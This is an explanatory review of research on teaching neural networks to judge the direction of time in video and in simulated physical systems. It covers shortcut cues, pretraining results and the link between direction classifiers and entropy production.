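# Learning the Arrow of Time: What Direction and Order Tasks Reveal About World Models

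## How the direction of time becomes something a model can learn

The arrow of time is the asymmetry by which a sequence of events is more probable in one order than in the reverse. Arthur Eddington coined the phrase in 1927 and traced the asymmetry to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. The laws that govern single particles do not have this asymmetry. *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems* (Roldán and Parrondo, 2012) gives the textbook example of a glass that falls and smashes. Shards leaping up to form a glass would break none of Newton's laws, but this is so improbable that nobody expects to see it.

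Much everyday motion has no visible arrow of time. *Seeing the Arrow of Time* (Pickup, Pan and colleagues, 2014) lists automatic doors, flexing fingers and a ball that bounces with little loss of energy as examples that look right in a reversed film. A cow eating grass looks wrong in reverse, and so does a dog shaking water from its coat, because chewed food does not turn back into grass and scattered drops do not return to the coat. People can judge such films without knowing any physics. Because film is easy to reverse, researchers can test whether a machine can do the same and what it would have to represent to do so.

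### A label that costs nothing

Much of machine learning depends on labelled examples, which are expensive when people have to write the labels. Reversing video clips provides labels without that work, because the original clip is known to be "forward" and the reversed copy "backward". In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) fed both versions of each clip to their network, so they could train it on large collections of online video that nobody had annotated for this purpose. The trained network is a direction classifier, a model that outputs the probability that a sequence is in its original order.

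This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training labels come from the data itself. Predicting direction is often only a pretext task, one that should push the model to learn features useful for something else. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Cell Event Recognition through Time Arrow Prediction* (2024), for instance, describes training on the direction of microscope films of living cells and then using the learned features to recognise events in the cells' lives. This approach assumes that a network needs features describing what happens in a clip to tell which way it runs. The assumption fails if the network finds a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Wei and colleagues found one in the black borders around some clips, where video compression had left faint patterns that differed with the direction of play.

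Judging direction is easy to confuse with an older task, putting shuffled frames in order. In *Shuffle and Learn*, Misra, Zitnick and Hebert (2016) took three frames from a stretch of video with strong motion and trained a network to classify whether they were in order. For the out-of-order examples, they kept the outer two frames and replaced the middle one with a frame from before or after the stretch. They counted both the forward order and its complete reverse as correct, because two frames of a hand and a coffee cup don't show whether the person is picking the cup up or putting it down. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Sorting Sequences* (2017) uses four frames and also treats each order and its reverse as equivalent, which reduces the 24 possible orders to 12 classes. It does so because opening a door and closing one both make a coherent video.

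A network could therefore score perfectly on either ordering task while holding no information about direction. From ordering, it learns that motion is continuous, so a hand moving between two places passes through the positions in between. The frames of a frictionless pendulum's swing are easy to put in sequence, but they don't show which end came first. A direction task tests only for that last bit of information, which the ordering tasks discard by design.

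A video does not always show which way time is running, because a reversed film of one event can look like an ordinary film of another. The label "backward" is then still correct for the file, but nothing in the picture supports it. *Retro-Actions* (2019) uses this ambiguity by reversing videos of things opening and training a recogniser on them as examples of closing.

### World models, frozen encoders and probes

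A direction classifier outputs a single number. Researchers now use reversed film to test more ambitious systems called world models, which learn how an environment's state changes and can be used for prediction or planning. In the basic form described in *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a world model takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state. The term's use varies between fields. Chu and colleagues note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves an agent's performance. These measures can disagree, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a plausible predicted future does not show that a model provides faithful control or is useful for decisions.

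A world model that assigns probabilities to sequences needs no extra training for a direction test. The experimenter runs a clip through the model forward and backward, then compares the model's prediction error, or the probability it assigns to what comes next, in the two directions.

Other models never output a prediction that anyone can inspect. An encoder turns video into features, which are long lists of numbers that other programs use. To find out what those features contain, researchers freeze the encoder by holding its weights fixed, then train a small classifier, called a probe, on the features. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports linear probes on every layer of a frozen encoder.

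How much information a probe can extract from an encoder depends on how powerful the probe is. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA, an encoder trained by latent prediction (predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, not their pixels). They tested the probes on pairs of nearly identical clips with opposite correct answers, and counted a pair only if the probe got both clips right. A linear probe got 47.5% of pairs right, while a probe that could relate features across time got 95.0%. Success with a linear probe suggests that the encoder represents the information explicitly, whereas a stronger probe could have computed more of the answer itself. In either case, success shows only that a probe can extract the information, not that the encoder uses it.

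### What the best direction classifier computes

*Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time* (Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski, 2019) describes the task as a guessing game. In a simple version, someone flips a fair coin and shows the player a sequence as it happened if the coin lands heads, or reversed if it lands tails.

Write x for the sequence on show and y for the same sequence in reverse order, and let p be the probability with which the world produces a given sequence. On heads, x turns up with probability p(x). On tails it turns up only if the world produced y, so with probability p(y). The coin favours neither side, and Bayes' theorem gives

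P(forward | x) = p(x) / [p(x) + p(y)]

P(backward | x) = p(y) / [p(x) + p(y)]

Divide the first line by the second and the denominators cancel. The odds that the sequence runs forward are p(x)/p(y), and their logarithm is

ℓ(x) = ln p(x) − ln p(y)

This is the log-likelihood ratio of the sequence and its reverse. Swapping x and y changes its sign, and it is zero when both orders are equally likely. For a small physical system driven from outside, Seif and colleagues write the same log-odds in terms of work and free energy.

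A network learns ℓ through training. It computes a score and converts it into a probability, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Averaged over many examples, this penalty is lowest when the network gives the true probabilities. Ji, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying nonequilibrium degrees of freedom in high-dimensional stochastic systems*, set the derivative of this objective to zero and found that the optimal score is exactly the log-likelihood ratio, provided the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. Showing the network every clip both forward and reversed keeps the classes balanced. If the classes were unequal in size, the score would shift by the logarithm of their ratio.

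The p in the formula describes the data, which physics only partly determines. Suppose the footage holds three films of doors opening for every one of a door closing. The best classifier will call each opening "forward" and each closing "backward", and it will be right 75% of the time without using thermodynamics. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery. In records from such a workshop, broken vases become whole, and a model trained on them would learn an arrow that points the wrong way for other households.

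### When the average equals entropy production

The average of ℓ over sequences in their true order is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between forward and reversed sequences, a standard measure of how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart. *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (Vodret, Pacini and Bongiorno, 2024) defines a process's irreversibility as this average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if each sequence is exactly as likely as its reverse. A single change is irreversible in a plainer sense if the reverse change is much less likely or much harder to bring about.

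Entropy production, the physical measure of irreversibility, is the total entropy that a process adds to a system and its surroundings. Parrondo, van den Broeck and Kawai (2009), in *Entropy production and the arrow of time*, showed that it is exactly related to how distinguishable a process is from its time-reverse. For a recorded series of data, Roldán and Parrondo give three conditions under which the average of ℓ per step, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, equals the entropy produced per step. First, the process has to be in a steady state, with statistics that don't change over time, while something such as a constant force or a temperature difference keeps it away from equilibrium. Second, the record has to include every variable relevant to the dissipation. Third, for each jump between states, the log-ratio of the forward and backward probabilities has to equal the heat released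 divided by temperature.

The steady state matters because definitions of entropy production disagree without it. *Entropy Production for Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (2022) compares a definition that reverses the record with one that runs the dynamics backward from the final distribution. They differ by the divergence between the distribution over states at one moment and at the next, which is zero once that distribution stops changing.

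### A three-state ring

Roldán and Parrondo test one of their estimators on a toy system with three states in a ring. The system gives one of the simplest examples of an arrow of time when its step probabilities are the same from every state. Suppose that at each tick it steps clockwise with probability 3/4 and anticlockwise with probability 1/4.

Reversing a record of this system turns every clockwise step into an anticlockwise one. A player who sees a single clockwise step should therefore guess "forward", with odds of three to one, and will be right 75% of the time. A second step does not raise this rate, since two steps that disagree cancel out. With three steps, the player can go by the majority. In a forward record, all three steps are clockwise in 27 cases out of 64 and exactly two are in another 27, so the majority is right in 54 cases out of 64, or 84%. The formula gives the same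 rule, because for a record of any length ℓ is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise ones, times ln 3.

The average per step is 3/4 × ln 3 − 1/4 × ln 3 = 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If the ring is a physical machine that meets the conditions above, this average is its entropy production per step in units of Boltzmann's constant.

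If the system starts with a probability of one third in each state, every state passes on its third and receives 3/4 of a third from one neighbour and 1/4 of a third from the other. The distribution therefore stays uniform, and its entropy stays at its maximum. Unordered snapshots would not reveal the direction of time, which shows only in how the system circulates around the ring. Entropy increases only outside the ring, as heat enters the surroundings. A classifier can therefore tell the direction of a process without tracking any increase in entropy in what it observes.

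Accuracy is also a poor measure of how strong an arrow is, because it cannot exceed 100% while entropy production has no upper limit. *The length of time's arrow* (2008) gives the average information that one observation provides about direction, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the information in one yes-or-no answer. A single step of the ring provides 0.13 nats. Vodret and colleagues imagine the opposite extreme, a river flowing uphill. If the reverse of a sequence never happens, ℓ is infinite, and a classifier that classifies every such film correctly cannot rank them by how much they dissipate.

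### What hidden variables take away

If an observer can tell only whether the ring is in state 0 or some other state, the record becomes a list of visits to state 0 separated by gaps whose lengths are independent of one another. The reversed record is exactly as probable as the original, so no classifier can identify the direction of time better than chance, however long the record is, even though the ring still produces 0.55 nats of entropy per step.

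Most cases are less drastic, but a partial record can never make a process look more irreversible than it is. *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"* (2022) briefly argues that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish, so the divergence measured on a partial record is a lower bound on the true entropy production. The argument holds only if blurring a record and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it and then blurring it.

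In *Learning entropy production via neural networks*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020) simulated a particle that moves along a track while a force field switches on and off. They trained a neural network on sequences of up to 128 positions, with the switch hidden. Longer sequences brought its estimate of entropy production close to the most that positions alone can yield, which is still only a lower bound on the true value. *Finite Measured Entropy Production Does Not Imply Finite Microscopic Irreversibility* (2026) shows that the gap can be unlimited, because measured entropy production can be finite while the underlying irreversibility is infinite.

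The bound strictly applies only to true probabilities. Vodret and colleagues caution that estimates from limited data can violate it, so they compute irreversibility on data they kept out of training.

A camera records no heat and nothing outside the frame. Sometimes what is visible still shows the direction of time. A damped pendulum, for example, swings less and less because its energy goes into microscopic motion, which Rahaman and colleagues point out is missing from the description of the pendulum. But when a classifier does no better than chance on a clip, the event may still have produced a great deal of entropy that the camera did not record.

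### Entropy, causation and permanence

A classifier can use any consistent difference between forward and reversed sequences, so a high score isn't enough to tell which one it used. One candidate is entropy. A model that represented entropy would get the sign of ℓ right, and its confidence would also rise and fall with the size of ℓ, including in the small, noisy systems that Seif and colleagues study, where a trajectory and its reverse are both plausible.

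Causation can also reveal the direction of time. Pickup and colleagues call seeing the arrow of time a special case of causal inference. They give a snooker break as the pattern to look for, in which one ball scatters many, whereas many balls almost never converge and stop, sending a single ball away. But the order of two events can reveal direction even when neither causes the other. Lightning flashes before thunder is heard, which fixes the direction of a recording, but the flash does not cause the thunder, because the electrical discharge causes both. Causation can also be present without revealing direction. A frictionless billiard ball turns round because it hits the cushion, but a film of the bounce looks just as plausible in reverse.

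Permanence covers two ideas. One is object permanence, the fact that objects continue to exist while out of sight. It applies equally whether a film plays forward or backward. In both directions, a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out the other side. A ball that vanishes behind the screen for good violates object permanence, and so does one that appears from nowhere. Direction labels on ordinary footage therefore do little to train a network in object permanence. Researchers usually test it by other means, such as the pairs of possible and impossible scenes that Punzo and colleagues used.

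A lasting change is a change of state that persists unless something undoes it. Such a change can show the direction of time even if it is easy to reverse. For example, a light stays on until someone flips the switch.

When an elbow knocks a wine glass off a table, entropy, causation and persistence all appear in the same event. The fall and the smash produce entropy, the elbow is the cause, the glass stays broken, and the shards that slide under the fridge still exist. When someone puts a cup in a cupboard and shuts the door, the hand causes the movement, and the cup continues to exist out of sight and stays where it is until somebody fetches it. But the only significant entropy comes from the heat of the person's muscles, which the camera does not record. Played backwards, the film shows someone taking a cup out. If cups go in and come out equally often in the footage, and the person's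 movements don't indicate the direction of time, the best possible direction classifier will be right half the time.

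## Natural video: classifiers that judge direction and frame order

Pickup and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer could tell the direction of time from motion without recognising the moving objects. They searched YouTube with more than 50 keywords, including "steam train" and "demolition", and kept 180 clips of six to ten seconds. They tried to exclude clips whose direction follows from general knowledge, such as the fact that animals mostly move head first or that clock hands turn clockwise. That left cues from gravity, friction and entropy.

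Time runs forward in 155 of the clips. The other 25 came from people who had reversed their films before uploading them. These 25 were a useful check because YouTube had compressed them after the reversal, so a classifier that relied on traces of compression would have mislabeled them as forward.

### Motion patterns, collisions and noise

The most successful method began with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of a picture moves from one frame to the next. The researchers cut the flow into small patches, described the directions of movement in each patch, and sorted the descriptions into 4,000 typical patterns, which they called flow-words. They then counted how often each flow-word occurred in a clip and trained a standard classifier on these counts to separate forward clips from backward ones.

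Since 86% of the clips ran forward, a classifier that always answered "forward" would have been right 86% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers had the classifier score each clip four times: as uploaded, mirrored left to right, reversed, and both reversed and mirrored. They added the first two scores and subtracted the other two, so reversing a clip only changes the sign of its total. A general lean towards "forward" therefore cancels out, and chance is 50%. On three test sets of 60 clips each, the method got 90%, 77% and 75% right, or about 81% on average. A general-purpose motion descriptor got 57%, 48% and 60%.

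Spreading motion was generally a poor guide to the direction of time. The correlation between how far each flow-word pointed outwards and its weight towards "forward" was 0.33 on one split of the data and less than 0.04 on the other two. Still, some of the most informative patterns look like effects of entropy. The strongest evidence came from the water in a reversed clip of a boy rising out of a pool in an inverted splash, and from the steam billowing from a train in a forward clip.

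A second method looked for one motion causing many, as in the snooker break. It counts how often separate moving regions merge into one, which should happen less in the true direction. It got 70%, 73% and 73% right. It failed on 50 clips, and flow-words failed on 10 of those. This is about the overlap expected if the two methods' errors were unrelated, so the merging count picks up information that flow-words miss.

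The third method rests on an earlier statistical result about causes and noise. Suppose each new velocity of a moving point depends on its previous two velocities plus a random nudge. A nudge can change later velocities but not earlier ones, so fitting this model to the true record leaves errors that are independent of the velocities that came before. Fitting it to the reversed record generally leaves errors that depend on the velocities preceding them in that record, but only if the nudges don't follow a bell curve.

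The researchers tracked points through each clip, ran both fits, and classified the clip by a vote among the points with a clear result. With strict settings, only five clips qualified, and the vote was right on four; random guessing would do at least this well about one time in five. With looser settings, the vote was right on 58 of 101 clips, which guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve. Of the three methods, this one has the firmest basis in the theory of causation but produced the weakest results.

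### Sorting frames to learn features

Researchers soon began using temporal tasks to train networks without human labels. They usually tested these networks on UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 online clips showing 101 human actions. A network first trained on the temporal task, then continued training with the action labels, a step called fine-tuning. Its accuracy at naming actions showed how much the first stage had helped.

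Misra and colleagues trained a network to judge whether three frames were in order. Their out-of-order examples changed only the middle frame, so the other two frames alone could not reveal the answer. They also rejected examples in which the replacement looked too much like the original. Pretraining on this task raised accuracy on UCF101 from 38.6% to 50.2%, compared with 67.1% for pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of human-labeled photographs.

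They also tried a two-frame version, a direction task on still images in which the network judges whether the first frame came earlier. Pretraining on this task gave 44.1% accuracy on one of UCF101's three test splits, compared with 50.9% for the three-frame task and 39.1% with no pretraining. Two stills often don't show which came first, as with the hand and the coffee cup, so the network could learn nothing from many of the labels.

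The three-frame network learned features that mostly captured body pose. When the researchers used them to search for frames similar to a given one, they found people in the same pose. After fine-tuning to locate people's joints in images, the network scored 84.7%, close to the 85.8% of one pretrained on ImageNet. Pose would help with the ordering task because a network that can detect that an arm is halfway up can place that frame between two others. Fernando, Bilen and colleagues objected in *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning With Odd-One-Out Networks* (2016) that such a network encodes only spatial information, even though its task is about time. They trained their own network to compare several clips from one video and find the one with shuffled frames, and it reached 60.3% on UCF101.

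*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Sorting Sequences* made the task harder by using four frames and 12 possible answers. To prevent shortcuts, it shifted each patch by a few random pixels, which stops a network from sorting frames by lining them up, and kept only one colour channel, which removes colour cues. Accuracy on UCF101 rose with the difficulty of the pretraining task, from 51.6% after a yes-or-no task to 53.2% after sorting three frames and 56.3% after sorting four. The best result was higher than the 50.2% of the earlier three-frame experiment, but the same type of network reached 47.8% here with no pretraining, so pretraining added 8.5 points, compared with 11.6 in the earlier work.

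Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Spatiotemporal Learning via Video Clip Order Prediction*, shuffled short clips instead of single frames. Still frames of a gymnast walking along a balance beam are consistent with movement in either direction, but a clip shows which way the gymnast is moving, so the task could treat the forward and backward orders as separate classes. The researchers left gaps between the clips because a shared frame would let a network solve the task by matching pixels.

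Ordering the clips still does not require an arrow of time. Each clip plays forward, so a network can detect that the gymnast is moving to the right and order the clips from left to right. The same method would work for a ball rolling without friction.

### Three suspected shortcuts

Wei and colleagues returned to judging direction in 2018 with far more data. Their network receives only optical flow, so it can't recognise anything by colour or texture. It processes the flow in two groups of ten frames and joins the results. Its last stage averages evidence across the picture, which lets researchers map the regions that favoured each answer.

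On Flickr videos, the network scored 62% with 20 frames in a single block and 81% with 20 frames in two groups. A low score can therefore result from the network's design and does not show that the footage lacks an arrow of time.

On UCF101 the network was right 98% of the time, but much of this accuracy came from shortcuts. About 46% of the clips have black borders, and one shortcut was the faint pattern that compression leaves in them. When the researchers set the borders to pure black, accuracy fell to 90%.

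To find out what else the network was using, the researchers took the 1,000 clips with the most confident answers and sorted them into 20 groups by their features. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. The network could use these filming habits to judge direction because reversing a clip turns a zoom in into a zoom out. When the researchers removed the camera's movement from the clips that software could stabilise, accuracy fell from 88% to 75%.

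The third suspected source of misleading cues was the video format. Common formats such as H.264 often store a frame as a set of changes from earlier frames, which might leave a trace of direction. The researchers collected 16,900 shots in formats without this feature, then made two H.264 copies, one compressed in forward order and the other in reverse. They trained and tested the network on every combination of the three versions. A network that relied on the traces would have done badly when trained on one H.264 copy and tested on the other. All nine accuracies were between 58% and 59.1%, so the format made no real difference.

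Wei and colleagues concluded that people can build datasets from ordinary online video without worrying about this cue. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because optical flow discards most fine detail, and a network trained on raw pixels might detect traces of the cue that theirs could not.

The same checks work for newer models. An experimenter can remove a suspected cue, or reverse it separately from the content, and see whether accuracy changes. But cleaning discards a lot of footage. The researchers got 147,000 clips from about 1.7 million Flickr videos, and kept 58,000 of 266,000 videos from Kinetics, a labelled collection of human actions.

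### Accuracy on the cleaned footage

The researchers trained one network on each cleaned collection and tested both on all the footage, alongside the flow-word method from 2014.

| Test clips | Flow-words | Network trained on Flickr | Network trained on Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 of the 2014 YouTube clips | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| Flickr | 62% | 81% | 73% |
| Kinetics | 59% | 71% | 79% |

Flow-words were competitive on the YouTube clips, which Pickup's team had picked for their strong physical cues, but did little better than chance on general footage. The networks came close to human accuracy on the two large collections. On the other collection's footage, each network scored eight points lower than the network trained on that footage, so part of what they learned was specific to one kind of video.

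The evidence maps show a mixture of cues. Predictions were confident for waterfalls and people walking on Flickr, and for shredding paper and crawling babies on Kinetics, but not for playing the ukulele. The researchers also collected 67 shots that film-makers had deliberately reversed, from 25 films including *Mary Poppins* and *Pulp Fiction*. The Flickr network identified 76% of them as reversed, compared with 58% for flow-words. The network used the way water falls and smoke spreads, and also the way fish swim forwards. It misclassified a shot in which Charlie Chaplin acted backwards so that the reversed film would look natural.

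The network did even better on one-second clips of people's lips as they spoke one of 500 words, judging direction correctly 97.6% of the time. After training on just ten of the words, it still reached 83.2%. The direction shows in how mouths form words, even though nothing in these clips breaks, spills or comes to rest.

### What the features were good for

Direction was a better pretraining task than order when everything else was equal. On UCF101, with the same basic network, Wei and colleagues got 55.3% accuracy after direction training, compared with 50.9% for the three-frame order task. When the input was the difference between successive frames, direction training gave 68.9% and the odd-one-out task 60.3%. But switching the input from frames to differences raised the direction result by 13.6 points, more than either gap between tasks.

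Results with the researchers' own flow-based network were more mixed. It reached 79.3% on UCF101 without pretraining, 84.1% with ImageNet pretraining and 86.3% with direction training on UCF101. Direction training on Flickr only matched ImageNet pretraining, and on Kinetics it gave 79.4%, about the same as no pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, only direction training on UCF101 beat both ImageNet pretraining and no pretraining, although the paper describes direction pretraining as consistently better. The advantage was clearer when they trained just the last layer on action labels. Direction features from the three collections then gave 55% to 59%, compared with 47.9% for ImageNet features and 38.0% for random ones.

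Naming actions is a weak test of whether a network has learned about time, since a basketball court is enough to identify basketball. *What Makes a Video a Video* (2018) describes ways to remove motion from clips without introducing other changes, and reports that this lowers accuracy by about 6% on UCF101 and 5% on Kinetics. Cruder methods had given 25% and 15%. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding that a well-known action-recognition network is unaffected by whether a video runs forward or backward. A network trained to judge direction could therefore score well on UCF101 by recognising bodies and equipment, regardless of what it had learned about direction.

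### Hand-made features against deep networks

In *Video Time*, Ghodrati, Gavves and Snoek (2018) tested direction for its own sake by comparing three deep networks on the 2014 YouTube clips. The first, an LSTM, processes frames in sequence and keeps a running summary. The second, C3D, applies filters that span both space and time. The third, their own design, has separate weights for each time step and gives each step access to all the earlier ones.

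Flow-words averaged 80.6%, compared with 80.0% for the LSTM and 57.1% for C3D. The new network reached 83.3%, which is about five more clips correct out of 180 than flow-words. The deep networks were pretrained on large labelled collections, while the flow-word classifier learned from 120 clips at a time. This result matches the table above, where hand-made features do well on a small set with strong physical cues but fall behind on large, varied sets.

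On UCF101, the new network reached 79.4% accuracy, the LSTM 67.5% and C3D 57.1%. The description of this experiment doesn't mention removing borders or camera movement, so shortcuts may have contributed to the scores. Accuracy varied widely by action. All three networks did relatively well on billiards and cliff diving, but the LSTM and C3D did worse than chance on a few actions, such as punching and drumming. Ghodrati and colleagues suggest that C3D does poorly because it learns which patterns occur together rather than how later frames depend on earlier ones.

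### From judging direction to predicting what is hidden

Predicting hidden parts of a video later became the main way to pretrain video encoders. The results above suggest some reasons. A direction label carries at most one bit of information per clip, and less if the clip looks plausible both ways. The 12 answers for four shuffled frames carry up to 3.6 bits, and the harder sorting tasks produced better features. A network that predicts hidden parts must predict many numbers per clip. It also has to represent what objects are and where they will be next, which a direction classifier can ignore whenever these look the same in reverse.

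In 2016, Misra and colleagues considered prediction but chose the order task instead because there are so many possible video frames. Latent prediction, the method behind V-JEPA, reduces this difficulty by predicting features instead of pixels. Before V-JEPA, *Skip-Clip* (2019) described an intermediate approach, in which a network learns to rank later clips, given an earlier one, instead of predicting the future.

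Epstein, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporal Dynamics from Cycles in Narrated Video*, trained a model to predict both the future and the past, so that a step forward followed by a step back returns to the start. They then tested the model on classifying direction, where it beat other self-supervised prediction methods without any training on that task's data or labels.

However, a model can learn to predict video without learning its direction. If a network is given the frames before and after a hidden part, it can do well at filling the gap by learning that motion is continuous, as in the early order tasks. The same method works on a reversed film.

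Researchers still use direction labels for more specialised training. *Self-supervised dense representation learning for live-cell microscopy with time arrow prediction* (Gallusser, Stieber and Weigert, 2023) used them to help a network find dividing cells. Since 2025, researchers have also added them to the training of some video-language models, which answer questions about video in words.

### Causation and entropy in the scores

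Ghodrati and colleagues separately tested their networks on what they call temporal causality. The networks had to assign short clips one of 174 labels, which distinguish, for example, putting something into something from only pretending to do so. C3D, the worst of the networks at judging direction, classified 28.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 15.7% for the LSTM, which was much better at direction. The comparison is uneven because C3D received 16 frames and the LSTM four, but it provides no evidence that skill at one task carries over to the other.

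A network can pass even this test by recognising a course of events, without representing what caused what. A better test would change the cause, for example by erasing the cue ball from a film of a snooker break. For comparison, the experimenter could erase a moving ball that touches nothing. If a classifier relies on the cause, erasing the cue ball should reduce its confidence more. Wei's team edited borders and camera movement in this way, but these cues are unrelated to causes in the scene.

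Simulated three-cushion billiards provides better evidence on entropy. Wei and colleagues generated 15,000 clips in which the balls lost energy through rolling friction, through collisions, or not at all. Their network judged direction correctly in 97% of the clips with friction and 95% of those with lossy collisions. When the balls lost no energy, it was right 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance if nothing in the clips shows direction. This result also makes it unlikely that the network relied on rendering artifacts, since those would have helped it in all three cases.

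The researchers then tried the network on 167 real tournament shots. They first warped each picture into an overhead view so that perspective would not make approaching balls appear to speed up. The network classified 85% of the shots correctly, compared with 59% for flow-words trained on the same simulation.

In the simulation, energy loss is the only source of the arrow of time, so the network must have learned some visible effect of it. The simplest candidate is that balls slow down. Slowing is a reliable sign of increasing entropy on a flat table, but not elsewhere. A ball rolling down a ramp speeds up even as friction turns some of its energy into heat, so a network that had learned only that moving things slow down would wrongly classify the video as running backwards.

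## Simulated and measured physical systems: when a classifier learns thermodynamics

Accuracy on billiard films cannot show whether a network tracks entropy production or only the slowing of the balls. Seif and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating systems so small that random jostling from their surroundings sometimes makes a forward film look reversed. Physics gives the exact probability that each film runs forward, so the researchers could check a network's confidence as well as its answers.

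### A guessing game with a known best score

Each system in the game is in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and an outside agent controls one setting, such as the strength of a magnetic field. In the forward process, the system starts in equilibrium with the setting at A, and the agent moves the setting to B on a fixed schedule. In the reverse process, the system starts in equilibrium at B, and the agent follows the schedule backwards to A. The player watches either a film of the forward process or a film of the reverse process played backwards, and guesses which it is.

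The setting goes from A to B in both kinds of film, so its movement can't be used to tell them apart. The "backward" films come from separate runs that start from a different equilibrium, unlike those in the experiments on natural video, which were reversed copies of the forward films.

The probability that a film shows the forward process is

P(forward) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(W − ΔF)))

Here W is the work that the agent does on the system during the film. ΔF is the change in free energy, which is the work the same change would take if the agent made it infinitely slowly. The difference, W − ΔF, is the dissipated work. β is 1 divided by the temperature in units of energy, so β(W − ΔF) is the dissipated work as a multiple of the typical thermal energy. Its average over forward films is the entropy production in units of Boltzmann's constant, including the entropy that the system produces afterwards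 as it settles into equilibrium at B.

The logarithm of the odds is β(W − ΔF), so in this game the log-likelihood ratio ℓ of a single film is its dissipated work in units of 1/β. A film runs forward with probability 52.5% if its dissipated work is 0.1 in these units, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. When the dissipated work is negative, the player should guess "backward", and will sometimes be wrong. A glass that dissipates one joule when it smashes at room temperature has a dissipated work of about 2 × 10²⁰ in the same units, so the direction of that film is practically certain.

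### A particle and two spin chains

The simplest system is a microscopic particle in a trap that pulls it towards the centre like a spring. The agent moves the trap at a constant speed. In most forward films the particle lags behind the trap, and in most backward films it runs ahead. The work at each moment is proportional to the lag, so the total work depends only on the sum of the particle's positions. ΔF is zero because the trap keeps its shape.

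Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes this kind of sum. It multiplies each number in the record by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The formula above uses the same function, so logistic regression with the right weights reproduces the formula exactly. The trained classifier was right 84% of the time, the theoretical limit.

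The other two systems are rings of ten spins, tiny magnets that point up or down and interact with their neighbours. In one, the agent reverses an external magnetic field, and the spins gradually turn to follow it. The work at each step is proportional to the magnetization, the sum of all the spins, so a weighted sum is again enough. In the other, the field stays constant while the agent changes the coupling between neighbours from one that favours opposite directions to one that favours the same direction, so the work depends on how many neighbouring pairs agree.

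The researchers simulated each chain at three temperatures. The table lists the accuracies from the lowest temperature to the highest.

| System | Theoretical limit | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle in a moving trap | 84% | 84% | not needed |
| Spin chain, changing field | 81%, 63%, 58% | 80%, 61%, 57% | not needed |
| Spin chain, changing coupling | 89%, 60%, 56% | 67%, 50%, 50% | 89%, 59%, 54% |

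Logistic regression fails on the chain with changing coupling because a weighted sum of spins can't measure whether neighbours agree. Two neighbours agree whether both point up or both point down, so both cases should move the score the same way. But flipping both spins reverses the sign of their contribution to the sum, so no choice of weights can achieve this. The 67% at the lowest temperature probably comes from the magnetization, which also changes during the film because the constant field favours one direction.

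A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the record. The researchers worked out by hand that four filters, one for each possible arrangement of two neighbours, let a network compute the probability exactly at a single temperature. But training rarely found this solution because networks of that size tended to get stuck on worse ones. Slightly larger filters, which also cover two successive moments, came close to the limit much more reliably.

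At the highest temperature, an accuracy of 54% is close to the best possible, since no method could have exceeded 56%. Nobody knows this limit for ordinary video, so a low score there may reflect either a weak network or an ambiguous film. The researchers therefore suggest benchmarking video classifiers on spin systems like the one with changing coupling.

### What the trained networks computed

To see what the networks had learned, Seif and colleagues first used them to produce "ideal" films. They started from a film that a network rated at about 50% and changed it step by step to push the rating towards certainty in one direction. They allowed at most one spin to flip per time step, so the film stayed physically possible. These films matched the physical picture of each process. This shows that the networks responded to broadly the right patterns, though many different rules could lead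 to the same ideal film.

In a second, more specific test, the researchers summarized each film by two quantities, the magnetization and the agreement between neighbours, each added up over blocks of ten time steps. They then trained logistic regression on these summaries. The classifier put its weight on the magnetization when the field changed and on agreement between neighbours when the coupling changed. The weights matched the values the researchers had derived from the formula for work, and accuracy on the changing-coupling chain rose to 88%, one point below the limit.

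This is good evidence that the classifier computed the work, but it benefited from the researchers' prior knowledge. They chose the two summaries because they knew that the formulas for work use them, so the classifier only had to pick the right one for each process. It did not discover that agreement between neighbours matters. Outside knowledge also helped when the researchers mixed films of both processes. A single large network did worse than the specialized networks, but a system with one network for each process, and a third to identify which process a film showed, did about as well as the specialized networks.

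In the published abstract of 2021, Seif and colleagues write that the algorithm "rediscovers the fluctuation theorem". Under this theorem, films with dissipated work w are exp(βw) times as common in the forward process as in reversed films of the reverse process. However, any well-calibrated direction classifier satisfies a rule of the same form. For example, if forward and backward films are equally common, and 73% of the films rated 73% likely to run forward do so, then that rating occurs about 2.7 times as often on forward films as on backward ones. This ratio is exp(1), where 1 is the log-odds of the rating. The rule holds whichever cue the classifier uses, even if it rates every film at 50%.

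The stronger evidence is therefore that the network's rating matched the theoretical probability for each film. This match did not depend entirely on the network's final function, which has the same shape as the theoretical formula. When the researchers tried two final functions with other shapes and added an extra layer so that the network could compensate, the match became worse but did not disappear.

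### Perfect accuracy with the wrong feature

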